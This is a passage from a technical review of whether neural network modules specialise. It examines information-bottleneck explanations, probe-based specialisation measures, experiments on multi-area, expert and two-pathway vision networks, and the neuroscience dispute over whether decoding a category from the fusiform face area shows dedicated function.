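By 2026, the dispute had not produced a general rule. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls the findings on compression inconsistent and notes that networks can perform well without it and badly with it. Researchers still use the principle. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies it to the training of language models, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty based on it to the training objective. Such a penalty doesn't depend on the two-phase account, because it rewards compression directly instead of assuming that ordinary training will produce it.

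### What Béna and Goodman's probes measure

Béna and Goodman's claims about the information bottleneck became more modest. In 2021, they wrote that the principle had inspired their five-neuron layer, which they said minimises mutual information with the picture and maximises mutual information with the digit. In 2025, they said only that probing is "similar in spirit" to the principle, because it measures how much irrelevant information a module has discarded.

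The 2021 description is too strong. The training objective rewarded correct answers to the parity problem and contained no term for I(X; T), so nothing minimised I(X; T) directly. The layer's width doesn't strictly limit it either. Even if each of the five activations is sorted into just 30 bins, they have 24.3 million possible combinations, or 24.5 bits, and about 16 bits are enough to give each of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures its own code.

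A much coarser layer would limit how much information gets through. If each of the five neurons could take only two values, the layer would have 32 states and could carry at most 5 bits. That would be enough for the ideal half in the 2025 task, which needs 4.32 bits, but not for both digits, which need 6.64 bits.

The 2025 comparison is reasonable, but the only irrelevant information its probes test for is the other digit. A left half could store a complete copy of the first picture together with the parity of the second digit. If the probes can read the first digit from the copy, and the right half does the same with the pictures swapped, F is 0.89, the same as for the ideal network, even though the left half has discarded nothing from its own picture.

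If each half keeps both digits and nothing else, F is 0, although each half has reduced two pictures to 6.64 bits. This network is much closer to the bottleneck's ideal than the one that stores copies. F measures how the two digits are distributed between the halves, while I(X; T) measures how much of the input remains, so neither can replace the other.

Neither the 2021 nor the 2025 paper measures I(X; T). One could estimate it for the five-neuron layer by training the network with noise in its neurons and using Goldfeld and colleagues' estimator, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For one of their curves, from a network with at most ten neurons per hidden layer, keeping the error to about 10% required four billion samples in theory, though they found that four million gave stable results. The method should therefore be manageable for five neurons,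 but probably not for a whole half of 100 neurons.

For the 2025 task with independent digits, the estimate should be compared with 4.32 bits. If the layer held only slightly more than that and the probes gave an F near 0.89, the bottleneck would describe well what the half had learned. If the layer held 15 bits, the halves could still have divided the digits between them, but there would have to be another reason why.

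## Does limiting information make modules specialise?

An information limit pushes each module to hold less, but that alone doesn't make the modules differ in what they hold. Whether it leads to specialisation depends on how the modules connect, how the system chooses between them, and how they are trained.

The bottleneck could also be a feature of specialised modules rather than the cause of their specialisation. Modules that specialise for another reason, such as sparse wiring, may also hold little irrelevant information, and probes on the finished network would give the same accuracies either way. To show that the limit causes specialisation, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else the same. Béna and Goodman varied the numbers of neurons and connections, which affects how much information a module can hold or receive but also changes how many weights the network has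 and how it learns.

### The checkerboard task

Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The information bottleneck as a principle underlying multi-area cortical representations during decision-making*, compared a network of three modules with recordings from monkeys that did the same task. A monkey sees a 15-by-15 checkerboard of red and green squares between a red target and a green one, and has to touch the target whose colour is more common on the board. The targets swap sides at random, so whether to reach left or right depends on the combination of the board's main colour and the layout of the targets, much as the answer to the parity problem depends on a combination of inputs.

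The monkey sees colour and layout together and answers by choosing a direction. Once it has chosen, it no longer needs the colour or layout. Kleinman and colleagues therefore predicted that an early brain area would hold all three and a later area would hold only the direction.

Kleinman and colleagues' network has 300 neurons in a chain of three equal areas, which are its modules. The colour and the layout enter the first area, and the third produces the answer. Training reduced output errors and penalised large weights, but did not penalise information. They then trained a small network to predict the direction, colour and layout from each area's activations around the moment of decision. ("Colour" here means the colour the network chose, which was sometimes wrong.) For the monkeys, they used another kind of classifier on neurons in the prefrontal cortex and in the premotor cortex, which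 is closer to the control of movement. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

| | Direction | Colour | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, first area | 94.4% | 93.4% | 99.0% |
| Network, third area | 99.4% | 51.1% | 54.3% |
| Monkeys, prefrontal cortex | 86% | 57% | 59% |
| Monkeys, premotor cortex | 88% | 51% | 52% |

All three can be read from the network's first area, but little except direction can be read from the third. Applying Béna and Goodman's formula to colour and direction gives an F of 0.47. F falls short of 1 because only the third area favours one of the two. The areas are successive stages of one computation rather than specialists in different inputs.

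The monkeys' two areas differ in the same way but much less, with an F of 0.08. The classifiers used only 2 to 49 neurons at a time, which may be why they did poorly on colour even in the prefrontal cortex. A poor sample of premotor neurons probably doesn't explain the difference between the areas, because the classifiers could read direction about equally well in both. The premotor cortex still carried some information about colour. In about a fifth of the premotor sessions, accuracy for colour was higher than in 99% of tests with shuffled trials, which would happen by chance in only about one session in 100.

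### How the network lost the colour

Kleinman and colleagues could inspect every connection in the network, so they looked for the point where the colour signal disappeared. The connections within the first area amplified the signal, but it was lost in the connections from the first area to the second. Any set of connections transmits some patterns of activity more strongly than others. Training had aligned the direction signal with the pattern that these connections transmitted most strongly, while they transmitted the colour signal only about as well as a random pattern.

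A penalty on irrelevant information should favour connections that block colour. The connections that Kleinman and colleagues studied merely failed to amplify it, and the random noise in each neuron could then mask what was left. Kleinman and colleagues doubled this noise when they collected activations for the classifiers, to prevent overfitting. The classifiers' near-chance accuracy for colour may therefore depend partly on the amount of noise.

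They also changed the network's settings one at a time and trained eight networks for each. The number of neurons, the learning rate and the penalties on weights and activity made little difference, but the wiring mattered a lot. Networks with three or four areas lost much of the colour information by the last area, while a network with a single area did not reduce its activity to the direction alone.

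The kind of connection also mattered. The main networks follow Dale's law, a rule from biology under which each neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all. Colour accuracy in the third area fell to chance when excitatory neurons had no more than 2–5% of the possible connections to the next area's inhibitory neurons. Without any of these connections, almost no colour information remained, however many of the possible connections between excitatory neurons were present. In networks without Dale's law, reducing the connections between areas reduced the colour information but never removed it.

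The amount of information that can cross between areas does not easily explain these results on its own. More excitatory connections should let more information through, yet the colour information did not return. Kleinman and colleagues conclude that the key design choice was a bottleneck in the connections, which is a claim about wiring. Starting weights also played a part. When 10% of the connections to inhibitory neurons existed, some networks kept colour information after training and others didn't.

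One of the reviewers, whose objections *eLife* published with the article, pointed out that Kleinman and colleagues never used the bottleneck principle in training, and that the principle does not predict which area should hold the compressed representation. In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Kleinman and colleagues had said that the principle predicts only that such a representation forms, not where or how. They wanted to rule out the alternative that every area keeps as much information about the input as it can.

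Another reviewer argued that if information about the stimulus enters at the first module, it will inevitably fade in later ones. Fading can't be the whole explanation, because direction was easier to read from the third area than from the first. Ordinary training is enough to explain this, however, since the direction had to reach the output but the colour did not. The first version of *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making* (Kleinman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cited work suggesting that ordinary training implicitly minimises a bottleneck objective, a claim that other researchers dispute.

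*Compressed Cortical Input Separates Control from Dynamics in Striatum* (2026) presents a more recent model with two recurrent modules. One represents the cortex and the other represents the striatum, a deeper region involved in habitual movement. The model directly limits the information passing between them by making the cortical module communicate with the striatal one through a narrow, noisy channel. After training by reinforcement learning on three tasks, the cortical module supplied simple control signals and the striatal module generated the timing. The proposed explanation is compression. If that is right, the modules should not divide the work this way when the channel is wide. The modules also differ in role rather than in the type of input they serve.

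### Putting a price on information

Hihn and Braun (2020), in *Specialization in Hierarchical Learning Systems*, made information costly during training. For each input x, a selector chooses an expert m, and the expert chooses an answer y. Training maximises

E[U(x, y)] − (1/β₁) I(X; M) − (1/β₂) I(X; Y | M).

U is the value of the answer, for example the negative of the error. I(X; M) is the information about the input used to choose an expert, and I(X; Y | M) is the information the chosen expert uses to answer. The fractions 1/β₁ and 1/β₂ are the penalties per unit of each kind of information, respectively.

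Specialisation increases the first of these penalties, the one on selection. If each expert handles its own kind of input, the choice of expert depends on the input, so I(X; M) is above zero. Rossigneux and Haroun measure specialisation as the mutual information between category and selected module, which cannot exceed I(X; M). The penalty on selection therefore discourages specialisation, and only the penalty on the experts can encourage it.

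For example, suppose there are four equally likely inputs, each with a different correct answer. Finding the answer takes 2 bits. One expert can use both bits while the selector ignores the input. Alternatively, the selector can use 1 bit to send two inputs to one expert and two to another, and the chosen expert can use the other bit to tell its two inputs apart. Both arrangements always give the right answer, so they differ only in how heavily their use of information is penalised.

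| Selector's price per bit | Experts' price per bit | Cost with one expert | Cost with two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Dividing the work among specialists reduces the total information penalty only if each bit is penalised more heavily for the experts than for the selector. If the experts' information is not penalised, dividing the work only increases the total penalty.

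Removing the penalty on the information each expert uses should therefore remove this incentive to specialise, but the experts might specialise anyway. If each expert can only separate two classes with a straight line and the problem needs several lines, no expert can handle the whole problem, so they have to divide the inputs. Hihn and Braun say their experiments demonstrate how limiting each expert's information leads to specialisation. Attributing the specialisation to the penalty, and not to what the experts are able to compute, requires a comparison with the same experts without the penalty.

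### Experts that compete to act

Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, did without a selector. Their agent consists of several small policies called primitives. At each step, every primitive turns the state of the environment, s, into an internal code, z, and pays for the information in it:

Lₖ = D_KL(p(zₖ | s) ‖ N(0, 1)).

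This measures how far the code of primitive k is from standard random noise. A primitive that ignores the state can use pure noise as its code, and the measure is then zero.

The same quantity determines which primitive acts. Each primitive gets the weight

αₖ = exp(Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ),

and the same share of the reward r. If two primitives use 2 and 1 nats, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Each primitive is trained to maximise

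Jₖ = E[αₖ r] − β_ind Lₖ − β_reg Σⱼ αⱼ Lⱼ,

where the last term discourages one primitive from dominating all the time.

Goyal and colleagues say that the information penalty does not stop several primitives from specialising in the same states, so they added the competition to prevent this. With both in place, training favours primitives that use information only in states where they can receive a large share of the reward.

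They report no run without the cost, and the smallest value they tried for either β was 0.001. Setting both to zero would not isolate the effect of the cost, because Lₖ would still determine which primitive acts. A primitive could then increase its share of the reward just by making its code less like noise, whether or not the extra information was useful. It would be better to choose the primitives by some other rule and compare training with and without the cost.

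Most of the paper's results are about performance. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze. The primitives started as four copies of a walking policy. The robot succeeded 68% of the time with three possible goals and 40% with ten, compared with 21% and 11% for a system with an explicit high-level policy. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how the primitives divided the work.

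More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which four primitives controlled a simulated figure that imitated recorded human movements. Different primitives were active in different clusters of states, which Goyal and colleagues cautiously call "a degree of specialization".

### Why modules may fail to specialise

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) argue that specialisation depends on the structure of the training data and the order in which a network learns it. Their explanation involves no limit on information.

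The simplest example has eight objects, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. The input describes these three features and includes an identity signal for each object, which is on only for that object. The network has to output the turns that lead to the object, along with a memorised action unique to it. The turns depend only on the features, but the network can also work them out from the identity signal, or from a mixture of the two.

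Whether the network learns the turns from the features or from the identity signals affects how well it handles objects it hasn't seen. When it uses the features alone, three different objects chosen at random are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. If it relies on the identity signals, it has to see all eight.

Jarvis and colleagues studied linear networks, in which every neuron passes on its weighted total unchanged, because they could calculate the whole course of training. Such a network learns several patterns that link inputs to outputs. The strength of each pattern at time t is

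π(t) = (λ/δ) / (1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) e^(−2λt/τ)),

where π₀ is its initial strength, λ measures how strongly the pattern links inputs and outputs in the training data, δ measures its strength in the inputs alone, and τ sets the timescale. Each pattern grows from almost nothing to λ/δ, and those with a larger λ grow sooner.

However, the patterns mix the two sources. In the training data, "large" always occurs with the identity signals of the four large objects, so the network learns them as parts of one pattern. The equations imply that a ninth of the network's signal for the turns comes from identity when each object has one identity signal of strength 1. Training does not correct this, because the mixture gives the right answer on every training example.

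Jarvis and colleagues showed that, on every dataset of this kind, networks without modules fail to learn from the features alone, although they could represent that solution. Modular networks succeeded only when the architecture completely separated the features and the turns from everything else. A module that still receives the identity signals will learn to use them too. They report the same findings for a nonlinear network trained to label handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

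A penalty on information would not obviously make modules specialise. The three features together identify the object, and the object's identity determines its features, so the features and the identity carry the same 3 bits. A module therefore holds the same information about the input whichever of the two it uses to compute the turns. The two solutions differ in how many examples they need, which mutual information doesn't measure.

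### Telling the explanations apart

Testing an information limit requires changing the number of bits a module can pass on without changing its neurons or connections. Suppose both halves of the digit network receive both pictures, and the network has to name both digits, which takes 6.64 bits. Each half passes its result to a shared set of outputs through five neurons. If each neuron has two possible values, the five can carry only 5 bits, so neither half can name both digits alone. With three values per neuron, they can carry up to 7.9 bits, which is enough for either half to name both.

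If the information limit causes specialisation, F should be higher with two values than with three, at least among networks that do the task equally well. If the number of neurons matters instead, F should be similar in both cases. F need not reach 1, because one half could pass on all the information about one digit and some about the other.

Penalising each bit during training might not divide the work between the halves as this fixed limit can. If the penalty per bit is the same for both halves, the total penalty is the same whether one half passes on both digits or each half passes on one.

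Adding noise to the connections between the halves can separate the effect of information from the effect of wiring. With Gaussian noise, a connection carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits per step, where S is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A network with one connection at S = 15 can therefore send up to 2 bits per step between its halves, and so can a network with four connections at S = 1. The two networks should get similar scores if F depends on how much information crosses between the halves, and different scores if it depends on the number of connections.

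For the checkerboard network, the most useful change would be to send the colour and the layout directly to all three areas. If the third area still lost the colour, neither its distance from the input nor the sparse connections could be the reason. A second version, trained to report the colour as well as the direction, would show whether the third area keeps colour when the task requires it. If it did, the result would fit both the bottleneck principle and ordinary training, so it could only rule out the idea that the wiring always removes colour.

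Testing the effect of training dynamics requires a different experiment, in which networks end with the same limit on information but reach it differently. One group could train with two-valued neurons from the start, while another could learn the task with three-valued neurons before switching to two-valued ones. If both groups ended up equally accurate but only the first specialised, the limit alone could not explain the difference.

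In the equations of Jarvis and colleagues, learning can change even when the information in the input does not. Giving each object eight identical identity signals instead of one adds no information, but it raises the share of the turn signal that comes from identity from a ninth to a half.

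## Do vision networks with separate pathways divide the work?

Two identical pathways in a vision network can learn to do different jobs even if researchers assign neither a role. In the clearest example, this happened in seven of ten networks with the same design, and it depended on the training objective. In other vision networks, the pathways differ because researchers gave each one its own labels or its own kind of input.

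Specialisation is emergent if the modules have the same design, input and training objective, so any division of labour has to develop during training. It is imposed if the researchers assign the roles. The digit network with shared inputs can show emergent specialisation. In the version with separate inputs, specialisation is partly imposed, because the researchers decide which half of the network gets which picture.

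### Two pathways that learn to predict video

Neuroscientists describe two main visual pathways in the mammalian brain. The ventral or "what" pathway supports object recognition, and the dorsal or "where" pathway supports motion perception and the control of movement. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) asked whether one network with a single training objective could develop both.

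The network receives short blocks of video. After one shared layer, it splits into two identical pathways, each with ten blocks of layers, and it joins their outputs at the end. Unlike in the digit network, no information passes between the pathways before they join. They can still influence each other during training, because the corrections to each pathway depend on an error that both helped to produce.

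For comparison, Bakhtiari and colleagues trained a network with one pathway, twice as wide as each pathway in the two-pathway network. Halving the width of two successive layers leaves about a quarter of the weights between them, so two narrow pathways have fewer weights than one wide pathway. The two-pathway network had 285,000 parameters, compared with 435,000 for the one-pathway network.

Both networks learned from UCF101, a set of 13,320 short clips of human actions from YouTube, but without the action labels. The training method, contrastive predictive coding, rewards a network for predicting its own later activations. The network turns each block of five frames into a list of activations, z. A second, recurrent network summarises five successive blocks and produces predictions, ẑ, for the next three. The loss is

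L = −Σᵢ log [exp(ẑᵢ · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ẑᵢ · zⱼ)],

where zᵢ comes from the block that actually followed and each zⱼ comes from a wrong block. The loss is low when a prediction matches the right block much better than the wrong ones. It contains no term for objects, for motion or for differences between the pathways.

Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that this would lead to a division of labour because prediction needs two kinds of information that are hard to represent together. A good code for shape stays the same when an object moves, while a good code for motion stays the same when a different object makes the same movement. In a single pathway, the two codes might compete for neurons.

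### Comparing the pathways with a mouse's brain

Bakhtiari and colleagues first compared their networks with recordings from five visual areas in mice watching 30-second films. They divided the films into blocks and calculated, for each brain area and network layer, how similar the responses to every pair of blocks were. A layer matches an area well if the same pairs of blocks produce similar responses in both.

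One pathway matched the ventral areas better, and the other the dorsal areas. The one-pathway network mostly resembled the ventral areas and matched the most dorsal area no better than an untrained network did.

They also labelled each artificial neuron as dorsal-like if neurons from the most dorsal area predicted its responses better than neurons from the most ventral area did. In the one-pathway network, 39% of the neurons were dorsal-like, compared with 17% and 60% in the two pathways. Since the two pathways are the same size, their average is also about 39%. Separating the pathways therefore seems to have sorted the two kinds of neuron without changing the number of each.

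### What the probes found

Bakhtiari and colleagues then froze the pathways and trained linear probes on the last layer of each. One task was to name the object in photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The other was to tell whether a cloud of dots was moving up, down, left or right. Only some of the dots moved in that direction, and the rest moved at random. Chance accuracy is 10% on the first task and 25% on the second, so the rescaled columns below use the 2025 formula from the digit experiments with a different chance level for each task.

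| | Objects: accuracy | Objects: rescaled | Motion: accuracy | Motion: rescaled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral-like pathway | 38.1% | 0.312 | 26.9% | 0.025 | 0.287 |
| Dorsal-like pathway | 33.2% | 0.258 | 73.8% | 0.650 | −0.392 |
| One-pathway network | 58.8% | 0.542 | 43.9% | 0.252 | 0.290 |

Pathway and task show a crossover interaction (F = 0.34), with the ventral-like pathway scoring higher on objects and the dorsal-like pathway scoring higher on motion. The pathways got their names from the comparison with mice, so the probes were also an independent check on those names.

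But the two sides of the interaction are very unequal. The dorsal-like pathway leads by 47 percentage points on motion, while the ventral-like pathway leads by only five on objects, so more than nine-tenths of F comes from motion. It seems fair to say that the dorsal-like pathway specialises in motion, but the ventral-like pathway is only slightly better than the dorsal-like one at objects and is not especially good at them.

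A five-point difference is probably too large to come from the choice of test photographs, since its standard error would be about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000. It is less clear whether other networks would show the same difference, because the published accuracies come without a measure of spread.

The motion scores also depend on how hard it is to detect the dots' motion. When the share of dots moving together fell from 100% to 50%, the ventral-like pathway's score fell a lot and the dorsal-like pathway's only a little. With 20% of the dots moving together, the dorsal-like pathway still scored almost 40%. Showing more frames improved the dorsal-like pathway's score, which suggests that it combines motion information over time, but the ventral-like pathway's score fell to about chance. Bakhtiari and colleagues don't say which setting produced the 26.9% in the table.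 That score is close to chance, so it probably comes from one of the harder settings, and the gap between the pathways might be smaller with an easier display.

The one-pathway network beat each pathway on objects by more than 20 points, but its probe had twice as many channels to read, so the gap doesn't show that separating the pathways reduced the information about objects. The fair comparison would be a probe that reads both pathways together, which the paper doesn't report. The motion result is easier to interpret because the dorsal-like pathway beat the one-pathway network by 30 points with half as many channels. Separation evidently made motion easier to read.

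Bakhtiari and colleagues also tested an untrained network. As in the digit network with shared inputs, the two pathways should score about equally before training, so the large gap on motion is good evidence that training had an effect.

### When the pathways do not divide the work

Bakhtiari and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts. Seven developed one ventral-like and one dorsal-like pathway. In two others, both pathways were more ventral-like, and in the remaining one, both were more dorsal-like. The table of probe accuracies describes a network that did divide the work, so the F of 0.34 does not estimate the average for networks of this design.

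The networks that split the work also predicted the video slightly better. The right block was among their top three choices 93.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the networks that didn't split it. This fits the idea that dividing the work helps, but only three networks didn't split it. Some random starts may also be better than others, and lead to both a clean split and good predictions.

More pathways did not help. Networks with four pathways matched every mouse area less well than networks with two.

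The training objective also mattered. When Bakhtiari and colleagues trained the same two-pathway design to name the action in each clip, using the labels that the first experiment had ignored, the two pathways developed similar representations, and both were more ventral-like. This may be because a single frame is often enough to identify the action, as when a swimming pool suggests swimming, but they did not test this. They ruled out the low resolution of their clips as an explanation, because networks that other researchers had trained on sharper videos matched the mouse areas no better overall.

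They conclude that two pathways and video are necessary but not sufficient for both kinds of representation, and that their model also needs the predictive objective. They tried only two supervised tasks, however, and acknowledge that a more natural combination might work as well.

Bakhtiari and colleagues report the object and motion probes only for the predictive network, so the evidence about the supervised network comes only from comparing patterns of similarity. If the supervised pathways had divided the work in a way that a mouse's brain does not, a comparison with mice could easily have missed it. But the researchers also compared the two pathways directly and found them alike, which makes a large hidden difference less likely.

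A known weakness of such comparisons is that standard measures ignore which neurons respond to what. Replacing each neuron's response with a suitable mixture of the neurons' responses could leave the distances between responses to different images exactly the same. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) uses this weakness to explain why three brain pathways with different functions all appear similarly aligned with the same image-trained network. When it used a measure that accounts for the tuning of individual neurons, the network was closest to the ventral pathway.

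Linear probes have much the same limitation, because a probe can undo the mixing by changing its weights. They can still show that the direction of the dots is easier to read from one pathway than from the other, a comparison that is missing for the supervised network.

### How each pathway gets its role

Either pathway in the two-pathway network can become the dorsal-like one. In the conference talk *Modeling specialized pathways of mammalian visual system with Artificial Neural Networks*, based on work with Blake Richards, Bakhtiari (2022) reported that the outcome depends mainly on slight statistical differences between the pathways' starting weights. Training then turns these into large differences.

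The talk also described attempts to choose each pathway's role in advance. In one, both pathways learned to predict video while one also learned to estimate the viewer's own motion. This produced a better "where" pathway but did not fully control which pathway took which role. Training one pathway on self-motion before the joint training was enough to control this.

These networks fall between emergent and imposed specialisation. The researchers trained one pathway on self-motion first, so its later success on moving dots is partly a result of that training. The other pathway had no such training, so if it became good at objects, that specialisation would still be emergent.

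### Two halves trained on different labels

*Deep learning in a bilateral brain with hemispheric specialization* (2022) describes a network made of two image classifiers with fully imposed roles. The design is based on the belief that the brain's left hemisphere specialises in specifics and routine, and the right in generalities and novelty. The researchers trained one classifier to name the fine class of each image and the other to name the coarse class, a broader group. For a photograph of a rose, these might be "rose" and "flower".

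They then froze both halves, joined their outputs and trained a new output stage on top. The purpose of freezing here, unlike in probing, is to preserve the division of labour between the halves, since training them further could make them more alike.

The researchers tested each half only on the labels it had learned, which fills two of the four places in the table.

| | Fine classes | Coarse classes |
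|---|---|---|
| Half trained on fine classes | Tested | Not tested |
| Half trained on coarse classes | Not tested | Tested |

Two accuracies from different halves and different tasks are not enough to calculate an interaction. A difference between them could mean that one half is better or that its labels are easier. Coarse labels are usually easier because there are fewer of them.

Testing each half on the other's classes would not give symmetrical results, because the fine class determines the coarse one. A half that recognises roses can also classify them as flowers, so its accuracy on the coarse classes should be at least as high as on the fine ones. A half that recognises flowers can't necessarily tell which kind they are. CIFAR-100, for example, has five kinds of object in each group. If the fine half were perfect, it would score 100% on both sets of classes. If the coarse half held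 only the correct group, it would score 100% on the coarse classes but about 20% on the fine ones, by guessing among the five.

| | Fine: accuracy | Fine: rescaled | Coarse: accuracy | Coarse: rescaled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine half | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Coarse half | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.81 |

F is 0.40, although each half has learned exactly what its labels require. The coarse half does not outperform the fine half on anything. In a real network, the coarse half might do slightly better than the fine half on the coarse classes, because it trained only on those. The interaction would be a crossover only in that case.

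Even a full table would provide little evidence about how specialisation arises. Each half learned its own labels separately, so a gap in probe accuracy would only confirm that the training had worked. Only the absence of a gap would be surprising. If a probe could identify the fine classes almost as well from the coarse half as from the fine half, learning to recognise flowers in general would have preserved most of the differences between the fine classes.

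The bilateral design is better suited to testing whether a division of labour is useful, because researchers can assign the roles and compare the result with networks that lack them. Bakhtiari and colleagues could only observe which of their networks happened to split. In *Deep learning in a bilateral brain with hemispheric specialization*, the bilateral network did better than several baselines of similar capacity, but it was beaten by an ensemble of two ordinary networks that had each learned both sets of labels.

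This considerably weakens the case for specialisation. Combining two networks often improves accuracy because networks with different random starts make different mistakes, which can partly cancel out. The ensemble had this benefit even though its members were not assigned different roles. The bilateral network's lead over the other baselines may therefore come as much from having two separately trained halves as from what each half learned.

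### Imposed roles in more recent networks

Separate pathways may also help by keeping two tasks from interfering with each other. In *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026) trained networks to name objects and work out where to grasp them, using about 150,000 images of roughly 450 three-dimensional objects. One network had a single pathway, and another of matched capacity had shared early layers and separate late ones.

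The network with separate late layers learned to grasp in significantly fewer passes through the data, and learned to categorise as well as a network trained only on categories. Mirebrahimi and colleagues traced the advantage to less interference between the corrections that each task makes during training. Bakhtiari and colleagues proposed a similar competition between shape and motion. But Mirebrahimi's team chose both tasks, and their conference abstract reports no probes of the frozen pathways, so it does not show how completely the pathways divided the information.

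Assigning tasks to pathways does not necessarily make a network more like a brain. *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, by Finzi, Margalit and colleagues, compared models with a large set of human brain scans. Models trained for the behaviours that neuroscientists associate with each pathway predicted the brain's responses poorly. A network with one self-supervised objective did much better and also reproduced the pathways' spatial separation. Its specialisation was emergent, but the researchers had built in some structure by adding a constraint that encouraged neighbouring units to respond similarly.

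Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also probed two visual streams in *ReGraph*, the nearest recent study to that of Bakhtiari and colleagues. Their network learned to recognise actions such as pushing something from left to right. The streams differ from the start. The dorsal stream receives 12 low-resolution grey frames and uses networks already trained to estimate depth, motion and salience. The ventral stream receives three higher-resolution colour frames and uses a network already trained on objects. The dorsal stream also sends signals to the ventral stream.

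Kang and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer and tested them in contexts that differed from those in the training examples. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. The last row is for a version of the network with no signals between the streams.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsal stream | 82.0 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 97.4 | 84.9 |
| Ventral stream | 55.0 | 59.7 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 76.4 |
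| Ventral stream, no dorsal signals | – | – | 59.2 | – | 58.4 |

The table's columns are layers, and the probes had the same kind of task at every layer, so the table can't show an interaction between stream and task. Even if a second task, such as naming the object in the video, revealed an interaction, it could come from the streams' different inputs and earlier training.

The jump in probe accuracy between ventral layers 2 and 3 shows how much a probe's result can depend on connections between the streams. Each ventral layer receives signals from the dorsal layer above it, so ventral layer 3 receives them from dorsal layer 4, where the probes are most accurate. Without these signals, accuracy in ventral layer 3 drops from 95.9% to 59.2%. In the connected network, the ventral stream contains the information but depends on the dorsal stream for it.

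## Does reading a class from a module show that the module serves that class?

Reading a class from a module shows only that the module's activity differs between that class and others. A module that exists to recognise faces may also respond differently to shoes and houses, and a classifier can use that difference even if nothing else in the system uses it. Neuroscientists have debated the same issue about brain regions since 2001.

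### The dispute over the face area

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called voxels. Blood oxygen rises with neural activity. In the 1990s, researchers used fMRI to find two patches on the underside of the brain that respond more to one category than to others. The fusiform face area responds more to faces, and the parahippocampal place area responds more to places. Some researchers concluded that each area is a module dedicated to its category.

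In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues tested the rival view that every category produces its own pattern of strong and weak responses across a wide area of cortex. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures.

They split each person's data into two halves and compared the patterns. If the pattern for chairs in one half correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the other half than with the pattern for shoes, they counted the identification as correct. The identifications were correct 96% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

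They then left out every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories in a comparison, and accuracy fell only to 94%. Signals can blur between neighbouring voxels, so they also left out their neighbours, and accuracy was still 92%. In older data on faces, houses and chairs, patterns evoked by photographs could be used to identify line drawings, and vice versa, so simple properties of the photographs, such as brightness, can't explain the result.

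Finally, Haxby and colleagues looked only at the voxels that responded most to faces. From the patterns there, they identified the category correctly in 83% of comparisons, and did better than chance for every category except shoes. They concluded that the face area is part of a larger representation of all objects rather than dedicated to faces.

Their figures for two of the regions fit the same kind of table as probe accuracies. Each entry covers comparisons between one category and the other seven.

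| Voxels that respond most to | Average volume | Faces | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 3.1 cm³ | 94% | 99% |
| Houses | 9.6 cm³ | 100% | 100% |

Béna and Goodman's formula gives an F of 0.05, and the small interaction is in the wrong direction, since accuracy in the face region is higher for houses than for faces. The comparison is unfair because the house region is three times larger and its accuracies are at the ceiling. The method also ignores the face region's stronger overall response to faces, which made the region famous, because a correlation compares the shapes of two patterns and not their average levels.

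Spiridon and Kanwisher (2002) replied with a similar experiment that used more varied pictures and the same number of voxels from each region. *Functionally localized representations contain distributed information* (Blauch, Aminoff and Tarr) summarises the results. Like Haxby and colleagues, they found some information about categories outside the regions that prefer them. But responses in the face area distinguished faces from another category much better than they distinguished two non-face categories, and the place area had a similar advantage for places. Spiridon and Kanwisher therefore argued that each area mainly processes one category.

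These results are compatible, because the first experiment showed that the face area contains information about other categories, and the second showed that it contains less about them than about faces. Cowell and Cottrell reproduced both results in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation* (2013), using a single model trained on six categories of photographs. Blauch and colleagues describe the model as a map that learned to group similar pictures without labels and had no built-in modules. The advantage for preferred categories therefore doesn't prove that there is a dedicated module either.

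### Objects in a network that knows only faces

A brain region's true function is unknown, so nobody can check whether decoding gives the right answer. Blauch and colleagues tried the same analysis on VGG-Face, a 2015 network whose function they knew because it had been trained only to tell more than 2,000 people apart. They treated its last layer before the outputs for individual people, a 4,096-unit layer, as a face module.

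They recorded this layer's responses to 80 pictures each of faces, body parts, objects and scenes, then trained a linear classifier for each pair of categories and tested it on held-out pictures. The classifiers made no errors on any pair that included faces, or on scenes against body parts or objects. Classifiers for body parts against objects, and for random pairs of categories from the ImageNet photo collection, made some errors but performed well above chance.

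Researchers who found the same evidence in a patch of cortex could have concluded that it was not specialised for faces. Yet this network had never been trained to recognise scenes or shoes. The experiment doesn't show how much the face training contributed to these accuracies, because there was no untrained network for comparison. That matters little for the claim that a module with one function can carry readable information about other things.

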